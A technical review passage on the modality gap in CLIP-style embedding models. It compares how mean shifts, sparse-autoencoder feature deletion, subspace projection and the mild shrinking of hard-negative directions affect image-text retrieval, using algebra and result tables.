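Deleting a direction is a causal test of whether it belongs to one modality alone. If retrieval gets worse, and rescaling the shortened embeddings isn't the cause, the direction was not purely modality-specific. Unchanged retrieval is weaker evidence that the direction was modality-specific, because it could instead have held noise, like the low-variance directions that Grzywaczewski and colleagues deleted, or shared content that other directions duplicate.

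Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether removing the modality-specific part harms performance. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that removing single-modality features closes the modality gap without harming performance. *TowerBridge* reports that removing the gap worsens retrieval in every CLIP model tested. The two studies removed different things, and simple algebra shows why that matters.

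### When is an offset harmless?

Suppose one subtracts a constant vector $c$ from every image embedding and a constant vector $d$ from every caption embedding. The dot product becomes

$$(x-c)\cdot(y-d)=x\cdot y-x\cdot d-c\cdot y+c\cdot d.$$

In a search for images with a fixed caption $y$, the last two terms are the same for every image, so only $x\cdot d$ can change the ranking. The shift is harmless if all images have the same component along $d$. In a search for captions with a fixed image, only $c\cdot y$ can change the ranking. For the shift to be harmless in both searches, each offset has to be orthogonal to the variation of the *other* modality.

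Cosine similarity adds a further condition because it divides the shifted embeddings by their new lengths. The squared length of a shifted image embedding $x-c$ is $1-2\,x\cdot c+\lVert c\rVert^2$, which depends on $x\cdot c$. So $c$ must also be orthogonal to the variation among the image embeddings, and $d$ to the variation among the caption embeddings.

The gap vector of CLIP ViT-B/32 comes close to meeting these conditions, but perhaps not close enough. By the figures given earlier, moving each mean halfway toward the other adds a term to the image scores with a standard deviation of about 0.017. That is larger than the average margins between right and wrong matches in the median model of *TowerBridge*, where the right image for a COCO caption scores on average 0.006 *below* the best wrong image, and the best right caption for an image scores only 0.012 above the best wrong one.

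### Moving the means

Liang and colleagues tried the halfway shift in 2022, and Schrodi and colleagues later deleted the few coordinates in which the two means differ most. Dhimoïla and colleagues point out that both edits made image-text matching worse. When they retested the coordinate deletion, an offset of 0.22 remained and a linear classifier could still separate the two modalities perfectly.

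*TowerBridge* compared several shifts on 24 CLIP models, including OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP versions. The researchers estimated the means from 5,000 COCO training images with five captions each, applied the shifts to the original embeddings and measured RSUM on COCO's validation set. No shift improved RSUM in any model.

The results follow a pattern that the algebra helps to explain. An image's average score over all captions is $x\cdot\bar y$. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two means, $g=\bar x-\bar y$ the gap vector and $\delta=x-\bar x$ an image's deviation from the image mean. Since $\bar y=m-g/2$, the average scores of images differ through

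$$\delta\cdot\bar y=\delta\cdot m-\tfrac12\,\delta\cdot g .$$

Each shift removes a different part of this expression:

| Shift | What remains of the differences in average score | Mean change in RSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Each mean moved halfway toward the other | $\delta\cdot m$ | −69.8 |
| Midpoint $m$ subtracted from both modalities | $-\tfrac12\,\delta\cdot g$ | −35.0 |
| Each modality's own mean subtracted | Nothing | −20.2 |

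The third column includes the effect of rescaling. Removing either term alone does more damage than removing both. One would expect this if the two terms partly cancel in the original model, so that removing one exposes the other. Images with high similarity to captions in general would then rank higher in every search. Removing the gap vector can cause this even if the vector holds no content, as long as it is slightly correlated with the variation among images.

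Rescaling causes much of the loss in the last row. When the researchers subtracted each modality's mean and compared plain dot products, RSUM fell by only 7.6. This agrees with Sharma and Saxena's finding that rescaling doubled the loss from deleting a direction close to the gap.

Yi and colleagues explain the damage more generally, arguing that retrieval depends on how well all pairs align and that translating a modality changes the distribution of its embeddings in arbitrary ways. However, some translations are provably harmless, and Chowers and colleagues use these.

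### Moving only along harmless directions

Chowers and colleagues move only the modality that the program searches through, such as the class names in zero-shot classification. As mentioned earlier, they first remove the part of the gap vector along which that modality varies:

$$g'=g-VV^\top g,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the principal components of the class-name embeddings. All names have the same component along $g'$, so the nearest name stays the same, as their Theorem 3.5 proves. Their experiments duly found no change in accuracy, but this confirms the algebra and says nothing about what CLIP stores along the gap.

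Closing the gap between the modalities improves robustness, defined here as the probability that the nearest candidate stays the same after noise is added to the candidates. For two candidates $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the origin at their midpoint, an image $y$ is closer to $x_1$ if $(x_1-x_2)\cdot y>0$. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate of the candidates adds an error with variance $2\sigma^2\lVert y\rVert^2$ to this quantity. Moving the modalities together along a direction orthogonal to $x_1-x_2$ shortens $y$ but leaves $(x_1-x_2)\cdot y$ unchanged, so the same noise is less likely to change which candidate is nearest.

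In CLIP ViT-B/32, the mean squared distance from an image to the caption mean is about 1.17, of which the gap contributes 0.67. Closing the whole gap this way, if possible, would reduce the standard deviation of the error by about a third.

An exactly orthogonal shift usually can't close the whole gap, because $g'$ is shorter than $g$. In CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, the embeddings of ImageNet's class names span the whole space, so little or no such shift is possible. Chowers and colleagues therefore also test a version that ignores components with little variance. With a threshold of 5 per cent of the variance, this version raised robustness by up to about 10 per cent and reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

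Closing the gap had similar benefits when the embeddings were rounded to save memory. The rounding was coarser than necessary because it used equal steps between −3 and 3, while every coordinate of a vector of length 1 lies between −1 and 1. A more realistic test reworded the answers to questions about pictures. Rewording moves embeddings along directions in which texts already vary, which violates the theorem's assumptions about noise, but closing the gap still made the models more accurate on the reworded answers.

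### Deleting single-modality features

Shifts remove only a constant, but Dhimoïla and colleagues delete every feature that their penalized sparse autoencoder classifies as unimodal. They encode each embedding, set the activations of its unimodal features to zero and rebuild the embedding from the remaining bimodal features.

The baseline is the autoencoder's full reconstruction, not the original embedding. The table gives recall at 1 on COCO in pools of 256 pairs, averaged over image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval.

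| Model | Original embedding (%) | Reconstruction (%) | Reconstruction, means subtracted (%) | Reconstruction, unimodal features deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 71 | 53.4 | 55.1 | 43.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 77 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 81 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 81 | 63.6 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 81 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 60.0 |

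Reconstruction alone lowered the score by 13 to 18 points, and deleting the features lowered it by another 3 to 5.5 points in five of the models and 10.4 in CLIP ViT-B/32. On LAION, the autoencoders' own kind of training data, deletion lowered it by less than 2 points in the same five models but by about 12 in CLIP ViT-B/32, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deletion does not harm performance. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed by only −1 to +2 points after deletion, but again from a low baseline. The reconstruction of CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 35.0 per cent, against 60 for the original.

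Without the alignment penalty, deleting the unimodal features lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's score on LAION by 22 points. This fits the earlier explanation that an ordinary matching-pursuit autoencoder puts much shared content into unimodal features. With a TopK autoencoder of the same size, also without the penalty, the drop was only 5 points. The size of the drop depends on how a particular autoencoder divides up the content, so it doesn't measure how much shared information CLIP's own modality-specific directions contain.

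Deleting the unimodal features brought the image and caption distributions much closer together. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured each embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image and tried to tell captions from images by that distance alone. Accuracy was 100 per cent for the original CLIP embeddings, 99 per cent after they subtracted the means and 63 per cent after they deleted the unimodal features. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Unlike a linear classifier, this test detects the differences in shape that remain after subtracting the means.

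Merged image and text distributions are evidence of a clean split between shared and modality-specific features only if the shared content survives, because deleting every feature would also merge the distributions perfectly. A useful control would delete random bimodal features with the same total energy as the modality-specific ones, to measure how much of the merging comes from the loss of energy alone.

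### Editing a picture with words

The same researchers also tested whether deleting the modality-specific part helps to combine a picture with an instruction. Each example in the FashionIQ data set has a photograph of a garment, a text such as "is not red but blue" and a photograph of a garment with the requested change. The query is usually the sum of the first photograph's embedding and the text's embedding. This sum includes the text's offset, so it lies away from the embeddings of real photographs.

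Dhimoïla and colleagues kept the full reconstruction of the photograph but added only the bimodal features of the text. The average of recall at 10 and recall at 50 rose in all six models, though by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. The effect on the position of the queries was larger. A classifier based on distance to the tenth-nearest target image could tell ordinary queries from real images with 86 to 99 per cent accuracy. For the edited queries, accuracy was between 61 and 77 per cent. (The paper gives both 63 and 77 for CLIP ViT-B/32.)

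This is practical evidence that unimodal text features push a query away from the images. It doesn't show that an autoencoder is needed to prevent this, because the comparison didn't test subtracting the mean text embedding from the query. Since the strongest unimodal features are nearly constant, that simpler correction might achieve much of the same effect.

### Projecting onto the common subspace

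Yi and colleagues conclude that projecting embeddings onto the intersection of the image and text subspaces, or rotating one subspace onto the other, can reduce the gap without harming performance. Their proof concerns the ideal hyperplane model described earlier. There, the similarity of image $i$ to caption $j$ is

$$x_i\cdot y_j=\sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)+\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j\cos\phi,$$

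where $w_i$ is the direction of pair $i$ inside the intersection, $\theta_i$ is the pair's angle to the modality means, and $\phi$ is the angle between those means. Projection removes the second term. Rescaling then divides out the sines and leaves $w_i\cdot w_j$, which is 1 for every match.

Projecting onto the intersection works in the ideal case because the embeddings of a matched pair already have the same direction there, and it can't create that agreement in a model that lacks it. In CLIP ViT-B/32, a large part of the distance between a picture and its caption varies from pair to pair, and projection removes this part only to the extent that it lies outside the intersection. The second term also differs between captions, so even in the ideal model, projection removes something that affects image-text scores as well as content private to one modality.

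### Shrinking instead of deleting

The directions that *TowerBridge* removes come from a comparison of right and wrong matches. For each caption, the researchers collect the five wrong images with the highest scores, and for each image the 25 wrong captions with the highest scores. These are the hard negatives. They then compute

$$D=\mathbb E\big[x\,y^\top\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[x'y^\top\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[x\,y'^\top\big],$$

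where $(x,y)$ is a matched pair, $x'$ is a hard negative for the caption $y$, and $y'$ is a hard negative for the image $x$. For a unit vector $u$,

$$u^\top D\,u$$

is the average of $(u\cdot x)(u\cdot y)$ over matches minus its average over hard negatives. If the result is negative, the direction $u$ raises the scores of strong wrong candidates more than those of right ones. The eigenvectors of $(D+D^\top)/2$ supply perpendicular directions of this kind, and their eigenvalues add up to the average margin between matches and hard negatives.

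The two most negative directions are related to the modality means. Averaged over 24 models, the first has an absolute cosine of 0.74 with the mean image embedding, and the second has an absolute cosine of 0.61 with the gap vector. The second direction is not the gap itself, since a cosine of 0.61 means that it captures only 37% of the gap vector's squared length ($0.61^2 \approx 0.37$).

Deleting both directions lowered RSUM in every model, by an average of 48.6, but shrinking them by 10 per cent raised it in every model, by an average of 7.8. Shrinking the most negative quarter of all directions changed RSUM by an average of +12.5 at 10 per cent, +7.9 at 20 per cent and −7.9 at 30 per cent, and deleting them changed it by −124.1.

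The idea for the mild shrink came from an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had access to the weights of 13 CLIP models and to $D$, and could edit any component. In all 13 sessions, it first tried to remove the gap using the actual difference between the means. Full removal lowered RSUM by between 44 and 112 on held-out training images, so the harm isn't specific to the eigenvectors of $D$.

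### Why deletion hurts and a mild shrink helps

The plane of the two directions hardly distinguishes a right caption from an arbitrary one. Within it, the average dot product is 0.100 for matched pairs, 0.099 for random pairs and 0.119 for hard negatives. This contradicts the interpretation of the loss of 48.6 as proof that the two directions hold content common to a picture and its caption.

The plane does reflect how popular an image is in search results. Some images, called hubs, appear near the top of the results for many captions that don't describe them. An image's coordinates along the plane's two directions have absolute rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.34 with how often it appears in the top ten, compared with 0.02 for a typical direction. Across random pairs, the plane's contribution to the score correlates at −0.63 with the contribution of all other directions, so the two partly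 offset each other.

An invented example shows how such a plane can be worth keeping but slightly too strong. Shrinking both embeddings by 10 per cent along a direction multiplies its contribution to the dot product by $0.9^2=0.81$. Ignoring rescaling, three images might have these scores for one caption:

| Image | Score from the plane | Score from other directions | Total | Total after 10% shrink | Total after deletion |
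|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right image | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | **0.281** | 0.200 |
| First wrong image | 0.140 | 0.165 | **0.305** | 0.278 | 0.165 |
| Second wrong image | 0.060 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.279 | **0.230** |

With the plane at full strength, the first wrong image ranks highest because the plane raises its score too much. Deleting the plane overcorrects, and another image, whose score the plane had been lowering, ranks highest instead. The measured effects are consistent with this account. Across 21 models, deletion raised hub captions' share of top-ten places from 33 to 66 per cent, whereas the mild shrink made both image hubs and caption hubs less dominant. The researchers note that this doesn't isolate the cause of the whole gain.

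These directions fit none of Zhao's three parts. Deleting them changes image-text rankings, so they aren't modality-specific, but they also hold almost no shared meaning about particular pairs.

The full method shrinks the most negative quarter of the directions by 10 per cent, finds the new hard negatives, then recomputes the quarter and shrinks it by 5 per cent. It raised COCO test RSUM in all 21 CLIP models tested, by 16.8 on average, and Flickr30k RSUM by 6.6. In the 18 models with reported gap lengths, the median length of the gap vector changed by only 0.1 per cent, so better retrieval evidently doesn't require a smaller gap. However, the models became slightly worse, by 1.9 points, at rejecting captions that mention an added object or attribute.

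The directions that the full method shrinks are close to the modality means, but shrinking only the plane of the two means is much less effective. With the same strengths, it raised RSUM on COCO's validation set by 2.3, compared with 16.1 for the full method. Shrinking random directions slightly lowered RSUM.

### How far do the studies really disagree?

RSUM adds up six recall figures, so dividing by six makes the losses roughly comparable with those in the other studies.

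| Study and edit | Baseline | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhimoïla and colleagues, unimodal features deleted | Reconstruction | COCO recall at 1, pools of 256 | −5.2 points |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues, means subtracted | Reconstruction | Same | +0.4 points |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues, halfway shift | Reconstruction | Same | −11.1 points |
| Chowers and colleagues, shift along $g'$ | Original embedding | Zero-shot and question-answering accuracy | None |
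| *TowerBridge*, two directions deleted | Original embedding | COCO RSUM, 5,000 images | −8.1 points per recall figure |
| *TowerBridge*, means subtracted | Original embedding | Same | −3.4 points per recall figure |
| *TowerBridge*, halfway shift | Original embedding | Same | −11.6 points per recall figure |

The studies agree that the halfway shift is very harmful, and they report similar amounts of harm. The result of Chowers and colleagues doesn't conflict with the others, because they never move the candidates in a direction that could change the ranking. The disagreement is about subtracting the means, which helped slightly in one study and hurt in the other.

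Pool size may explain part of this. A pool of 5,000 images contains many more close competitors than a pool of 256, so a small error in the scores changes more rankings. The two retrieval directions can also respond differently. *TowerBridge* reports a check on CLIP ViT-B/16 using Flickr30k with one caption per image. Subtracting the means raised recall at 1 from 71.0 to 73.7 per cent for finding images but lowered it from 73.2 to 69.1 per cent for finding captions, and RSUM fell by only 1.8. Another possible factor is that Dhimoïla and colleagues subtracted LAION means from COCO embeddings, which left an offset of 0.35 in CLIP ViT-B/32. That offset can't be the whole explanation, since subtraction also raised average recall on LAION itself.

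The feature deletions would be easier to interpret with the original embedding as the baseline. One could compute the part of each reconstruction that comes from unimodal features and subtract only that part from the original embedding, which would preserve whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Testing the result on the full COCO pool would then measure how much removing those features lowers performance, separately from any loss caused by using an autoencoder.

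### Retraining the model

Editing a finished model does not show whether training could find a better arrangement. *TowerBridge* trained a single matrix, applied to both image and text embeddings, to separate matches from hard negatives. Training could have deleted the directions that $D$ identifies, but it only reduced their average weight in the dot product to 0.90 and left the others at about 1.015. This raised RSUM on COCO's validation set by 17.1, close to the 16.1 from the formula. Retrieval training thus also led to mild shrinkage, although it was stopped after 50 steps to protect ImageNet accuracy.

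In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) train models to close the modality gap. They report that this has little consistent benefit for retrieval but clearly helps with tasks that depend on groups, such as clustering images and captions by topic.

The difference makes sense because clustering compares distances within a modality with distances between modalities. In CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO, the mean squared distance is about 1.0 between two unrelated photographs and 1.39 between a photograph and its own caption, so a clustering program would tend to group the unrelated photographs first. Retrieval never makes that comparison, since all its candidates come from the same modality. Subtracting the means also brings photographs closer to their captions, so it may provide part of the clustering benefit without retraining.
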